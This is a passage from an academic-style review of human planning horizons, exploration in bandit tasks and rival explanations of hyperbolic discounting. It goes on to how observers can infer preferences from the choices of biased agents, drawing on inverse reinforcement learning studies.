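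The forgetful learner with the knowledge-gradient rule best predicted choices in held-out games. This rule values information but assumes that the next observation will be the last useful one. The fitted forgetting rate implied that people behaved as if the probabilities changed about every five trials, although the experimenters had told them otherwise.

However, the knowledge-gradient rule is hard to tell apart from full planning in these games. When fitted to choices simulated from the optimal planner, it assigned those choices an average probability of over 90 per cent. The comparison on human choices was also slightly uneven, because Zhang and Yu reduced computing time by giving the forgetful optimal planner the forgetting rate they had estimated for the knowledge-gradient rule. A much simpler rule, which usually picks the best-looking option and otherwise picks at random, did almost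 as well as the knowledge-gradient rule once they fitted the parameters to each person. It even did better on the early trials, when information should matter most.

In a second experiment, people seemed to ignore the value of information altogether. *The Nature of Belief-Directed Exploratory Choice in Human Decision-Making* (Knox, Otto and colleagues, 2012) used a "leapfrog" task with two options. From time to time the worse option's payoff jumps above the other's, but people see only the payoff of the option they choose. The study found that people kept updating their beliefs about the option they couldn't see, as an ideal planner would, but then chose whichever option they believed would pay more on that trial.

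Such a person still explores. Suppose the worse option has a 10 per cent chance of jumping ahead before each trial, and she keeps choosing the one that was better when she last checked. If her option's payoff has stayed the same through n chances to jump, the other option has jumped either once or never. The odds that it has jumped are n × 0.1/0.9, or n/9. After ten chances, the other option is more likely than not to be better, so she switches. A planner would check sooner, because finding out early also helps on later trials. Someone who updated her beliefs only on what she saw would have no reason to check.

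The threshold also depends on how often she thinks the options change places. If she believes the chance is 20 per cent, she switches after five unchanged payoffs instead of ten, and might look like a planner with more accurate beliefs. In *Planning for uncertainty*, a commentary on the experiment, Yu (2012) suggests asking participants how often they expect a change. Success at the task is also poor evidence of planning because, as Yu points out, adding random choices to the short-sighted model in Knox and colleagues' simulations made it pick the better option nearly as often as the ideal planner did.

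### Why the two bandit results differ

In Evans and colleagues' terms, the first experiment favours an update-myopic agent with C_m = 1 and the second a reward-myopic agent with C_g = 1. The results differ partly because the teams compared different models. Knox and colleagues compared a learner that reacted only to what it saw, a short-sighted agent with good beliefs, and a full planner. None of these valued just one further observation, so their experiment didn't test the rule favoured in the other study.

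The tasks also differ, because what a person learned about an option stayed true until the last trial in Zhang and Yu's games but was soon out of date in the leapfrog task. People may well explore differently in the two settings. In *Humans Adopt Different Exploration Strategies Depending on the Environment*, Ferguson, Fyshe and colleagues (2023) gave the same 30 people a bandit with stable payoffs and one with changing payoffs, and found that people's strategies depended on the task.

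An agent with C_g = 1 and constant noise can't be right in general, because its behavior doesn't depend on how many trials are left. In two experiments with 250 people, Solopchuk and Dayan (2025, *Multifaceted confidence in exploratory choice*) found that people explored more when a game had more trials left. They may have been deliberately seeking information or choosing more randomly because they had time to recover, so the result doesn't establish the knowledge-gradient rule either. Mental effort also matters, since people in the dissertation *Belief-directed exploration in human decision-makers* relied less on their beliefs about unseen changes and explored more at random when they had to do a second task at the same time.

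For a bandit task with stable payoffs and a known end, the update-myopic agent with a forgetful learner is the better model to start with. If payoffs keep changing, a greedy agent with good beliefs may be enough. In both cases, the modeller should estimate people's beliefs about change as well as their planning horizon, because either can produce the same amount of exploration.

### What else a fitted depth can represent

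A fitted depth may reflect something other than how far ahead people plan, and the experiments rule out some alternatives better than others. Noise is the easiest to exclude, provided the task includes both near and distant rewards or, like the three-stage task, makes each strategy predict a different pattern. Pruning is a bigger problem for a model with one cutoff. If someone follows good lines for six steps and abandons bad ones after one, the fitted depth may be three, which describes neither. Huys and colleagues could separate pruning from a limited planning depth because they knew in advance which moves might end a search, but a modeller rarely knows this in everyday problems.

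Learned values can make someone who plans only a few steps ahead appear to plan further. In the problem with a reward of 3 at the fifth step, someone with C_g = 3 who has learned from experience that this path ends well will choose it as often as a full planner. To tell the two apart, the experimenter must change the distant reward. A full planner who knows of the change responds at once, while someone relying on learned values responds only after new experience. Keramati and colleagues' moving reward works this way, but a modeller who only observes someone in a familiar, stable setting cannot run this test.

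People can also reach distant rewards without searching step by step. *Interplay of approximate planning strategies* (Huys, Faulkner and colleagues, 2015) describes how people break hard problems into simpler subtasks. Someone who groups familiar moves into units of four may plan eight moves by looking only two units ahead. Her planning depth, measured in button presses, would then reflect her familiarity with the task more than how much she can compute.

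### Whether anyone has observed replanning

Most of these studies infer replanning from a fitted model. The researchers record moves, assume that people compute new values before each move, and check whether those values predict it. They don't know what the person had intended to do next. In the board game and the bandits, each step also brings new information, so even a perfect planner would change its next move.

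The gem puzzles come closest to showing planning directly, because a player who retraces her path has abandoned a route. Eluchans and colleagues counted these reversals but excluded everything after the first one from their estimate of planning depth. A reversal doesn't show how much of the route the player had planned. She may have found a mistake in a complete plan or reached the end of a short one.

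The task with six boxes could test more cleanly whether people replan. On half of the trials, Huys and colleagues had people enter their last two to four moves together, without feedback in between, and took success as a sign that people searched the tree. Suppose an agent with C_g = 3 has four moves left. If it must enter them all at once, it chooses the first three without considering the fourth payoff. If it enters them one at a time, it can consider that payoff after the first move and may change its second. Since people already know the map and payoffs, a consistent difference between the two conditions would be evidence of replanning caused by a moving horizon.

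Experimenters could also ask people for their whole plan at the start and then let them depart from it, much as studies of present bias compare people's predictions with their choices. Asking for a plan might make people look further ahead, so the experiment would need a second group that isn't asked for one.

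## Deciding whether a hyperbolic curve is a preference or a limit on foresight

The tests for present bias and planning depth treat k and β as measures of how much a person cares about later rewards, but someone who cares equally about every date can produce the same numbers if she misjudges what a later reward will be worth or doubts that it will arrive. Suppose smoking gives Fred pleasure worth 8 today and causes him harm worth 10 later, and he acts as if the harm were worth 7. He may see the harm clearly but care less about it because it is in the future. He may care about it fully but underestimate it. Or he may think there is a 30 per cent chance that it will never happen.

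All three explanations fit a single day's smoking. They differ on whether he will break his plans, whether he would want someone to hold him to them, and whether stopping him would do him any good.

### A patient agent with a blurred view of the future

Gabaix and Laibson study an agent that doesn't discount the future. To judge a reward t days away, it imagines the reward and gets an impression s = u + ε, where u is the true value and ε is a random error with mean zero. Distant events are harder to imagine, so the error's variance grows with the delay, as Nt. The agent also knows that the values of such events are normally distributed around zero with variance V.

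A striking impression of a distant event is probably exaggerated, so the agent should shrink it. If its estimate is w × s, the expected squared error is (1 − w)²V + w²Nt. The first term is the cost of shrinking the true value, and the second is the cost of letting noise through. The sum is smallest when (1 − w)V = wNt, which gives

w = V/(V + Nt) = 1/(1 + at), where a = N/V

If the error is also normally distributed, Bayes' rule gives this estimate. Since the impressions are right on average, the average estimate of a reward worth u is u/(1 + at). To an observer who knows u, the agent looks like a hyperbolic discounter with k = a.

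Other patterns of noise produce other discount functions. If the agent perceives the present without noise and all future dates with equal noise, it looks quasi-hyperbolic with δ = 1, and an error variance of V/4 gives β = 0.8. It looks exponential only if the error variance grows exponentially. Gabaix and Laibson also derive a similar hyperbolic curve without assuming noisy impressions. If an agent pictures only five of the 20 features that matter in an event, it responds on average to a quarter of any difference in value. If picturing a feature takes effort in proportion to the delay, and total effort is fixed, the number of features the agent pictures falls as 1/t.

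The assumption that the agent expects events to be worth zero on average is important. Gabaix and Laibson defend it on the grounds that good and bad events are both common, and that even a pleasant event uses up time the agent could spend on something else. If the agent instead expects an average of 1, its estimates move towards 1 as the delay grows. With a = 0.1 per day, an event worth −1 then seems neutral ten days ahead and pleasant beyond that, and an event worth 0.5 seems better the further away it is. Someone who only cared less about the future would never value a good event more for being later, so this pattern would be evidence of poor foresight.

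The agent reverses its choices much as a naive hyperbolic discounter does. Suppose one reward is worth 10 and another, ten days later, is worth 15, with a = 0.1 and V = 100. Thirty days before the first reward, the agent's estimates average 2.5 and 3, and it picks the larger reward 53 per cent of the time. When the first reward is available, the agent sees its value of 10 exactly, while its estimate of the other averages 7.5. It now picks the smaller reward 69 per cent of the time. Gabaix and Laibson write that all such agents would take the early reward at that point, but their formula implies that only a majority would, because the agent's estimate of the later reward is still noisy.

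Only an observer who knows the true values can predict this reversal. The agent expects its later impressions to be more accurate but doesn't know which way they will move, so it would have to be paid to commit in advance and give up that information. For problems with many periods, however, Gabaix and Laibson assume that the agent acts as if it will never get a new impression. This is the update-myopic agent's mistake with C_m = 0. An agent that makes this mistake sees no benefit in being able to choose later, so it would be indifferent to a free commitment.

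### An unknown risk of losing the reward

Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, started from the risk that a promised reward never arrives. If the reward disappears at a constant rate λ, called the hazard rate, the chance that it survives for t days is e^(−λt), which gives exponential discounting. But the recipient may not know λ. Suppose her beliefs about it follow an exponential distribution with mean k. Averaging the chance of survival over those beliefs gives

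∫ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) × e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k)/(1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

where λ runs from zero to infinity. The curve flattens because a reward that lasts a long time probably faces a low hazard.

For the same reason, this agent doesn't reverse its choices. If the reward is still there after s days, high hazard rates have become less likely. By Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies its old beliefs by e^(−λs), which gives another exponential distribution with the lower mean k/(1 + ks). The chance that a reward due on day T will arrive is now

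1/(1 + k(T − s)/(1 + ks)) = (1 + ks)/(1 + kT)

The factor 1 + ks is the same for every T, so it cancels out of any comparison between two dates. The agent therefore meets Lattimore and Hutter's condition for time consistency.

With k = 1, Sozou's agent values $100 on day 30 at $3.23 on day 0 and $110 on day 31 at $3.44, as the hyperbolic discounter does. If neither sum has disappeared by day 30, the agent's k has fallen to 1/31. It values the $110 at $106.56 and waits, whereas the hyperbolic discounter still has k = 1 and takes the $100. But if a stranger offered Sozou's agent $100 today or $110 tomorrow, and the agent knew nothing about the risk, it would take the $100.

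Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, point out that some economists use "hyperbolic discounting" to mean that a person is more patient in a problem with later dates, and others use it to mean that she changes her mind about the same problem as the dates approach. Sozou's argument explains only the first. Dasgupta and Maskin add that his agent should become more determined to wait. The gap between the two sums does grow, from 21 cents to $6.56, but their ratio stays the same, so without noise the choice doesn't change.

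Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, proves a more general result. Whatever the risk, a person who updates her beliefs about it by Bayes' rule keeps to her plans if and only if her underlying time preference is exponential. If it is, she looks less impatient about distant dates exactly when the hazard falls over time. Human mortality rises after childhood, so Halevy adds that people don't know how frail they are. Each year survived is a sign of good health, and this can outweigh the effect of ageing. Over a few weeks, people more plausibly worry that a promise will be broken than that they will die.

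A different kind of uncertainty does cause reversals. Dasgupta and Maskin imagine a blackbird that can watch only one of two bushes, either of which may ripen early. Suppose the raspberries are worth 10 and should ripen on day 10, and the blackberries are worth 15 and should ripen on day 20. Each bush starts with a 4 per cent chance of ripening on any given earlier day, and crows may strip it first, at a rate of 0.1 per day. On day 0 the raspberries are worth 4.7 to the bird and the blackberries 5.6. If neither has ripened early by day 10, they are worth 10 and 8.2. Much of the blackberries' value came from the chance of early ripening, and part of that chance has gone.

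The bird is right to switch, so it has no reason to commit. But Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that animals evolved an urge suited to typical uncertainty, which misleads them when an experimenter fixes the dates. A pigeon that learns this from repeated trials should start to commit, as some of Ainslie's did. A sensible response to risk may therefore have produced something that works like a present-biased preference. Whatever the curve's origin, a modeller who wants to predict an animal's choices needs to know whether the animal now updates its beliefs about the risk.

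### Hyperbolic choices without any delay

If people misjudge delayed rewards because the judgement is difficult, they should make similar errors in an equally difficult problem that involves no waiting. Enke, Graeber and Oprea tested this with 500 participants in *Complexity and Time* (2025). In the delayed version, participants used choice lists to show how much money at an earlier date, usually the same day, was worth as much to them as $40 to $52 later. The delays ranged from a week to seven years, and the payments were hypothetical.

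The undelayed version, or "mirror", replaced each month of delay with a 4 per cent cut. A participant might have to value "$50 shrunk 12 times", with any payment made immediately. The right answer is $50 × 0.96^12, or $30.64, whatever her time preferences. Everyone did both versions in random order, and the main comparison uses only the version each person did first.

In the mirror, where payments were cut repeatedly instead of delayed, participants valued them too low after a few cuts and too high after many. If the cuts were months of delay, these valuations would look like hyperbolic discounting. The implied annual discount rate fell by 5.6 percentage points for each extra year in the delayed version and by 4.8 points for every 12 extra cuts in the mirror, 86 per cent as much. (The regression table in Enke and colleagues' manuscript gives 5.76 and 5.14, or 89 per cent.) People's answers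 in the two versions had a correlation of 0.34 after controlling for differences between the problems. Fitting the quasi-hyperbolic model to the mirror gave β = 0.85, even though the mirror had no delayed payments.

Enke and colleagues then gave 645 other people lists of hypothetical delayed payments and asked after each list how certain they were that their true valuation lay in the range they had chosen. The researchers call any shortfall from 100 per cent certainty "cognitive uncertainty", and found it in 75 per cent of decisions. The implied annual discount rate was 4.5 times as high for delays of about a month as for delays of seven years when participants were uncertain, and twice as high when they were certain. Participants also answered two of the lists twice, and gave different answers 60 per cent of the time.

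When people were certain of their decisions and made them consistently, the discount rate fell with delay only a tenth as fast as it did for the other decisions. Enke and colleagues conclude that errors cause at least 90 per cent of the decline. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a correlation, because people who feel sure of their answers may differ in other ways too. The estimates of β also leave more room for a real preference. They were 0.72 for uncertain decisions and 0.87 for certain ones, and a value of 1 would mean no present bias. The pattern also appeared among 500 people who had a chance of receiving real food-delivery vouchers, each valid for one week, so it does not depend on hypothetical payments.

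Enke and colleagues made the problem harder by giving 302 people the payments or dates as sums to work out, such as "$(4\*8/2)+(8\*9/2)-12" for $40, with 25 seconds to answer. Average uncertainty rose from 21.7 to 35.2 per cent, and the implied discount rate fell about 28 per cent faster with delay than in the simpler version. The time limit may have contributed, since they never used the sums without it.

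Another test is to split a delay in two. Suppose someone values $50 in a year at $35 today, but also at $40 in six months, which she values at $32 today. No discount function allows this, because the weights on the two halves of the year must multiply to the weight on the whole. Participants made this kind of error to a similar extent with real delays and in the mirror, but those who reported no uncertainty did not make it. Much of the curve therefore comes from treating long and short intervals too much alike.

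These errors differ from the blurred foresight in Gabaix and Laibson's model. In the mirror, nothing about the future is unknown, so the difficulty must lie in combining an amount with a number of steps. This matters for replanning because $100 on day 30 and $110 on day 31 are one day apart no matter how soon those days are. Someone who only misjudges long intervals therefore has no reason to switch to the $100 when day 30 arrives.

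Enke and colleagues tested this by moving both payment dates four or six months into the future. With real delays, the implied annual discount rate fell by 4.2 percentage points, as present bias predicts, and the fall was unrelated to cognitive uncertainty. In the mirror, the rate rose by 3.8 points. They conclude that this comparison measures present bias reliably, while a β estimated from the shape of the whole curve partly measures mistakes.

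### Disputes over the mirror and over money

The mirror comes from *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024), which compared lotteries with sure payments described in similar terms. A 10 per cent chance of $25, for instance, became 10 per cent of $25 for certain. People made much the same apparent errors with both. In *Decisions under Risk are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) reply that the design confused people. They found that the result depended on the 75 per cent of participants who had made a mistake on the comprehension questions. In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answers that the errors remain among the other 25 per cent if one compares means instead of medians.

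That dispute concerns risk, but participants could likewise misread "shrunk 12 times" as a delay. The evidence that complexity affects choices over time would then have to come from the uncertainty reports and the harder sums, neither of which uses the mirror. Both suggest that complexity matters, so the conclusion about money looks fairly secure even if the mirror exaggerates the effect.

It doesn't follow that present bias in general is a mistake. In the effort experiments, the interval between the two work dates was the same whether people chose in advance or on the day, so errors about long intervals can't explain why they wanted to do less once the work was due. Enke and colleagues suggest that choices about consumption may be as hard to calculate as choices about money, but this is a bigger problem for studies that estimate β from a range of delays than for those that repeat the same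 choice.

Blurred foresight could still explain part of the effort results, since Gabaix and Laibson's agent changes its mind as a date approaches. They cite an experiment by Imas, Kuhn and Mironova in which people divided their work more patiently if they had to wait an hour before deciding. However, Augenblick and colleagues' participants already knew the work well when they made their choices.

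Reddinger's result is harder to explain by poor foresight. If people see the future more clearly when they have a reason to think about it, they should be less present-biased when a choice is certain to take effect. He found that they were more present-biased, although his estimates were imprecise.

### Which observations separate the accounts

The table assumes that each account is the only source of the curve and that the agent facing an unknown risk has no other time preference.

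| Source of the curve | Reverses as the dates approach? | Wants commitment? | Effect of experience or more thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present-biased preference | Yes | Only if it foresees the reversal | Same discounting, but more demand for commitment |
| Blurred foresight | Yes, on average | No | Less discounting |
| Unknown constant risk | No | No | Depends on whether promises are kept |
| Errors about long intervals | No | No | Fewer errors |

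Reversals in choices about work mean that neither an unknown constant risk nor errors about long intervals can be the whole explanation. But the reversals don't distinguish a naive discounter from Gabaix and Laibson's agent, which doesn't discount. Gabaix and Laibson prove that an observer who fits a discount function to this agent's choices will still recover 1/(1 + at).

Demand for commitment should distinguish a hyperbolic preference from limited foresight, but the evidence is mixed. Gabaix and Laibson take people's reluctance to pay for commitment as support for their account, in which foresight is blurred. An agent with blurred foresight might accept a free commitment out of indifference, but its acceptance shouldn't depend on how much it had cut its work earlier. In Augenblick and colleagues' experiment, acceptance did depend on this.

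Gabaix and Laibson therefore propose watching how people learn. With experience, someone with a present-biased preference should keep discounting as before but come to want commitment, while someone with blurred foresight should become more patient and never want commitment. They cite Bisin and Hyndman's finding that people procrastinate less as they gain experience with a task. This fits better foresight, but a present-biased person who learned to anticipate her own delays might also procrastinate less. The preference account better fits the workers in *Self-Control at Work*, whose contract choices came to reflect their present bias more closely with experience.

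Some evidence suggests that measured discount rates are not always fixed preferences. Gabaix and Laibson describe monkeys that seemed to discount rewards by 10 per cent a second in an abstract computer task but very little when the same choice resembled foraging. Their account predicts this difference because monkeys are familiar with foraging. It also predicts that people with higher IQ scores discount less, which several studies have found, although these people may also have different preferences.

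Researchers can measure perceived risk more directly by asking people how likely a delayed payment is to arrive. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* splits Sozou's explanation into two claims: that this probability falls hyperbolically with delay, and that people value a reward at its amount times the probability. If someone thinks a payment due in 30 days has a 77 per cent chance of arriving but values it at 40 per cent of its amount, risk explains less than half of her discounting.

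People also respond to uncertainty about how large a reward will be. In *Discounting Future Reward in an Uncertain World* (Story, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2023), participants learned how the prices of farm products moved and then decided when to sell them. Across three experiments with 158 people in total, participants discounted future sales more steeply when prices were more volatile, even though a random change was as likely to raise a price as to lower it. Gabaix and Laibson's agent ignores outside risk of this kind if it leaves expected utility unchanged. Before attributing a steep curve to poor foresight, a researcher should therefore check whether the reward itself is uncertain.

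For choices about money, the best working assumption is that errors produce most of the curve and present bias produces a small part. For choices about work and consumption, it is better to start by assuming a present-biased preference, with some allowance for poor foresight.

### What each account implies for welfare

If Fred has a present-biased preference, his earlier and present selves disagree about smoking. On any earlier day, he judges that a cigarette's harm outweighs its benefit by 10 to 8, but on the day itself, he judges that the benefit outweighs the harm by 8 to 7. An immediate cost of slightly more than 1, such as a tax, would make him stop. Whether that makes him better off depends on which self's weights count. Economists often side with the earlier selves, but no record of his choices can show that this is right.

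With blurred foresight, Fred has no such conflict. He gives the harm its full weight but estimates it at 7, so he loses 2 by his own standards each time he smokes. As a remedy, Gabaix and Laibson favour better information or more time to think. They cite a programme that taught older workers how delaying retirement would raise their pensions and increased the share still working a year later by four percentage points. A tax would also stop Fred from smoking and leave him better off, but he wouldn't ask for one.

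If Fred is right that there is a 30 per cent chance the harm never comes, he gains 1 on average from each cigarette, and a tax that stopped him would make him worse off. If he is wrong, he needs better evidence about the risk. When someone doubts that a promised payment will be made, the remedy is to make the promise more reliable.

Enke and colleagues argue that policy should try to reduce the errors behind hyperbolic choices about money rather than accommodate those choices as preferences. But encouraging patience doesn't always reduce these errors. People in the mirror task were too impatient over a few steps and too patient over many, so encouraging them to give more weight to all later payments would have corrected the first error and worsened the second.

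Fred's repeated failure to quit makes the risk account unlikely for him. Suppose the 30 per cent is the chance that the danger passes overnight. If it hasn't passed by morning, he should count the harm in full and quit, but he smokes again. It is harder to tell whether he has a present-biased preference or blurred foresight. He knows the medical facts, but he may be unable to imagine having the illness. If he smoked less after spending time with patients who have it, that would suggest his foresight had been poor. A present-biased preference would explain his smoking better if the visits changed nothing and he asked a friend to lock away his cigarettes.

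## Inferring preferences from the choices of such agents

If Fred asked a friend to lock away his cigarettes, an observer would learn more about what he wants than she would from watching him smoke for another month. To infer his preferences, she can list the kinds of person Fred might be, use the agent models to compute how likely each kind was to do what he did, and give more weight to the kinds most likely to have done it. Computer scientists call this inverse reinforcement learning. Most of their methods assume that people's mistakes are random, so to understand Fred the observer also has to include people who discount hyperbolically or plan only a few steps ahead.

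### Running the model in reverse

In the textbook, a candidate agent θ has a utility function, a noise parameter α, beliefs about the starting state, a discount constant k, a label for naive or sophisticated, and a cutoff C_g or C_m. The observer gives every candidate a prior probability P(θ). After seeing actions a₀, a₁, ... in states s₀, s₁, ..., she updates by Bayes' rule:

P(θ | actions) ∝ P(θ) × P(a₀ | s₀, θ) × P(a₁ | s₁, θ) × ...

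Each factor after the prior is the softmax probability that an agent described by θ would take the observed action, given its beliefs at that point. The observer doesn't need to track delays, because d is zero for every action the agent actually takes.

Suppose one candidate puts off a task each day with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.3. Each day of delay triples the odds in favour of the first, so if the two start out equally probable, the odds are 27 to 1 after three days of delay. To infer the agent's preferences, the observer adds up the probabilities of all candidates with the same utilities, whatever their noise, discounting or cutoff. If two biases explain the choices equally well but imply different preferences, she remains uncertain which preferences the agent has.

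The method also works when the observer knows the utilities and wants to find the discount function. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) uses the times at which a person switches from one action to another, because the two actions should be worth the same to her at that moment. An agent that switches from the $110 to the $100 nine days before the $100 is due must have k = 1, because only that k gives the two sums equal value at that time.

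### A task done at the last minute

The textbook applies this method to a ten-day version of its procrastination problem, again with a cost of 1 for working and a reward that shrinks by 0.1 a day. The agent waits eight days and works on the ninth, the last day when work still brings the reward. The observer knows these costs but not the reward, which she thinks could be 0.5 or any whole number from 2 to 8. She also considers five noise levels, from α = 0.1 (nearly random) to α = 1,000 (nearly perfect).

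The textbook compares two observers. One assumes that the agent doesn't discount, and the other also allows naive hyperbolic discounting, with k equal to 0, 0.5, 1, 2 or 4. The textbook reports the probability each observer assigns to last-minute work, and the other figures in the table follow from the textbook's priors.

| Estimate | Assuming optimality | Allowing naive discounting |
|---|---|---|
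| Expected reward with two days left | 0.5 | 3 |
| Probability of last-minute work | 0.005 | 0.2 |
| Expected reward once the agent has worked | 5 | 6 |
| Likely α once the agent has worked | 1 or less | 100 or more |

An agent that doesn't discount should do the task on the first day if the reward is 2 or more. If we assume the agent is optimal, eight days of waiting make it over 99 per cent certain that the reward is 0.5, which is too little to justify the work. The predicted probability that the agent will do the task at the last minute is therefore 0.005. This seems too low, since students often do their work the night before a deadline.

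The figure of 0.2 mostly reflects the share of reward and k combinations in which the agent works after waiting eight days. With little noise, 16 of the 40 combinations produce eight days of waiting. The agent then works in four of these (k = 2 with a reward of 4, and k = 4 with a reward of 6, 7 or 8). In the other 12, it lets the deadline pass because the reward is 0.5 or because it discounts a larger reward too steeply even on the last day. The share is therefore one in four, and including noisier candidates lowers it to about one in five.

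When the agent does work, the observer who assumes optimality has to explain why it missed a good option eight times. None of the careful agents she considers would do so, and she concludes that it chooses almost at random. Her estimate of the reward jumps to nearly 5, which is not far from the 4.4 she started with. Because near-random choices are weak evidence about rewards, she in effect ignores eight days of evidence. The observer who allows for discounting had already considered agents that wait and then work, so she raises her estimate of the reward and hardly changes her estimate of the noise.

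The full sequence of actions is roughly 100 times as likely under the assumptions that allow discounting. The two observers also predict different behavior if the agent gets the same task again. The one who assumes optimality gives the agent about an even chance of working on the first day, while the one who allows for discounting expects it to wait until the ninth day again.

However, both observers assume that the work is equally hard every day. If the effort varied, as in Hyndman and Bisin's deadline problem, a patient agent might wait eight days for an easy day. An observer who ignored that possibility would mistake the delay for present bias.

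### Someone who never explores

A short planning horizon can distort an inference in a similar way. In another of the textbook's examples, a person repeatedly chooses between chocolate, which she knows, and an untried option. She thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the untried option always gives champagne, worth 20 to her, and a 70 per cent chance that it always gives nothing. An observer who knows all this wants to infer how much she values chocolate. The observer thinks the value is either 25 or a whole number from 0 to 19, and sees her choose chocolate on the first trial.

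With T trials, a full planner tries the other option unless chocolate is worth more than 6T/(0.3T + 0.7). This threshold is 9.2 for two trials and 15.9 for nine. An observer who assumes full planning and sees the person choose chocolate therefore estimates its value at 15.5 if the person has two trials and at 19 if the person has nine. The observer concludes that the person likes chocolate almost as much as champagne.

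If the observer also allows for reward-myopic agents, her estimate stays close to 15 in both cases. A person with C_g = 1 chooses chocolate whenever it is worth more than 6, however many trials there are. The textbook's prior gives C_g = 1 a probability of 0.4, and observing no exploration raises that probability, especially when there are many trials. A company that assumed full planning would keep recommending what its customers already buy, even to those who would have welcomed encouragement to try something else.

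### Comparing the inferences with people's

Evans and colleagues (2016) applied the method to the restaurant grid and asked people to interpret the same routes. Their program gave equal prior probability to all values of the utilities, beliefs, k and α within fixed limits. The naive route follows the direct street and ends at Donut North. Assuming the agent knew the restaurants well, the program found two good explanations for this route, that the agent was very noisy or that it was naive. A naive agent must prefer the vegetarian meal to the donut, or it would not have set off in that direction, but not so strongly that it would have walked past the donuts.

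In the first experiment, 120 people saw either this route or the sophisticated agent's detour and rated four explanations for it from 1 to 3. They rated giving in to temptation highest for the naive route and avoiding temptation highest for the detour, above explanations such as a wish for variety or for a long walk. The four explanations were among the most common ones that people wrote in a pilot study, so temptation comes to mind without prompting. But the instructions had ruled out false beliefs by saying that the agent had accurate knowledge of the restaurants, and participants had already seen its preference when they watched it go to the vegetarian restaurant twice.

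The second experiment removed this help. Thirty-one people wrote their own explanations of the naive route, and 40 explained the detour. The agent might now be unaware that Donut South was open, or might prefer the donuts at Donut North. In the detour problem the noodle shop was closed, and the agent might have set out for it by mistake. For each route, the three leading explanations were the same for people and the program. Time inconsistency ranked below false beliefs and ordinary preferences.

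This ranking arises because Bayesian inference penalises explanations that need a coincidence. The program scores each explanation by the probability it gives the route, averaged over whatever the explanation doesn't specify, such as the agent's utilities. A naive agent takes this route only if its utilities lie in a narrow range. If one in 20 naive agents would take it, compared with half of the agents that don't know about Donut South, the route favours ignorance by ten to one. Repeated choices can reverse the ranking, because an agent would probably correct a false belief about opening hours within a month of lunches but could still be tempted every day. A single walk is therefore weak evidence of time inconsistency, and Fred's long record is more useful.

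In the third experiment, 50 people saw an agent choose donuts in two episodes and take the detour to the vegetarian restaurant in another. Of these people, 54 per cent said the agent preferred the vegetarian restaurant. The program gave that preference a probability of 0.59, and a higher probability if the prior made high noise less likely. If the program had not allowed for time inconsistency, it would have inferred a preference for donuts and treated the detour as an error.

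The 54 per cent that Evans and colleagues describe as a majority is consistent with an even split, since their 95 per cent interval of ±7 points includes 50. That interval also looks too narrow. If each person answered once, 7 points is one standard error, and the 95 per cent interval runs from about 40 to 68 per cent. Fifty tosses of a fair coin produce at least 27 heads, or 54 per cent, about one time in three.

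The closeness of 54 per cent to 0.59 means little, because 54 per cent is a share of people and 0.59 is a degree of confidence. If all 50 people had been 59 per cent confident and had given the likelier answer, they would all have chosen the vegetarian restaurant. The result is evidence against the idea that people simply tally choices, because a tally favours donuts and only 46 per cent chose them.

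All three experiments measure the program against human judgement. This is reasonable for simple everyday scenes, where people have a lot of practice, but people could share the program's mistakes. The paper lists finding another standard as a priority.

### When a bias reveals more

A simulation provides another standard, because the researcher sets the true preferences. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with eight biases, including noise, optimism, a low discount factor and a planning cutoff, and measured how well an observer could infer what they wanted. When the observer knew the exact bias, biased behaviour was often more informative than rational behaviour, which the researchers had expected to be the easiest to interpret.

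In one small grid, a hole lies between the agent and the larger of two rewards. A rational agent detours around the hole to reach the larger reward, whether the smaller reward nearby is worth 1 or 0. An agent that looks five steps ahead takes the smaller reward if it is worth anything. An observer can therefore infer whether the smaller reward has value from the five-step agent's choice, but not from the rational agent's.

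Noise can help for a similar reason. The diner Tom chose the French restaurant 89 per cent of the time at α = 1, which implies that he values it 2.1 more than the Italian one. A perfect chooser would go there every time, whether the difference was 2.1 or 0.1. Chan and colleagues prove that in some problems an observer can infer a noisy agent's preferences completely from its choice probabilities but can learn nothing about a rational agent's preferences from its choices. The observer must know α, though, and needs enough choices to estimate the probabilities precisely.

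Their main test used 20 random problems with ten states, two actions and 64 possible sets of rewards. With 30 observed choices, seven of the eight biases had at least one setting that made inference more accurate than rational behaviour did. The exception was a distorted view of gains and losses. This comparison favours the biases because it uses the best setting of each. Many other settings made inference worse.

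The effect of planning cutoffs is clearer in a simulated driving task, where a driver with one of four sets of preferences had to merge between cars. With a horizon of seven steps, the driver merged in much the same way whatever its preferences. With three or five steps, a driver with a strong preference for speed left the road to overtake. The observer gave the true preferences a typical probability of 50 per cent at three steps, 44 per cent at five and 25 per cent at seven, the last of which is no better than guessing among the four sets.

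These results apply directly to the reward-myopic agent, which matches one of the simulated biases, but they are much less informative about the naive hyperbolic discounter. In the formula that Chan and colleagues use for hyperbolic discounting, a reward r that arrives after d steps without other rewards is worth r/(1 + krd). The agent prefers r₁ to an r₂ that arrives one step later exactly when 1/r₁ − 1/r₂ is less than k, a condition that doesn't depend on d. So the agent never switches from the $110 to the $100 as the dates approach, and an observer has no broken plans from which to infer its preferences.

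An experimenter can use the same measure of information to choose a task before collecting data, as Dubey and colleagues did with their reward trees.

### What a wrong model costs

Chan and colleagues also tested an observer who assumed softmax noise when the simulated person had a different bias. Her conclusions were often worse than if she had ignored the behaviour and kept her prior. Suppose an agent that looks four steps ahead goes to a nearby reward because a better one is more than four steps away. An observer who thinks the agent considered both will conclude that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the distant one, or more, and she will become more confident of this each time the agent repeats the choice.

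Fixing the observer's noise parameter at α = 10 probably made the damage worse. An observer who estimated α could respond to puzzling behaviour by inferring more noise, as the observer who assumed optimality did in the procrastination example. She would learn little, but would be less confident in a false conclusion.

An observer who modeled the bias roughly correctly recovered much of the loss. Observers who knew the type of bias but not its strength often inferred preferences much better than those who assumed the agent's errors were random. Mistaking a planning cutoff for steep discounting, or the reverse, also did less harm than assuming random errors. This is useful because the two are hard to tell apart in people.

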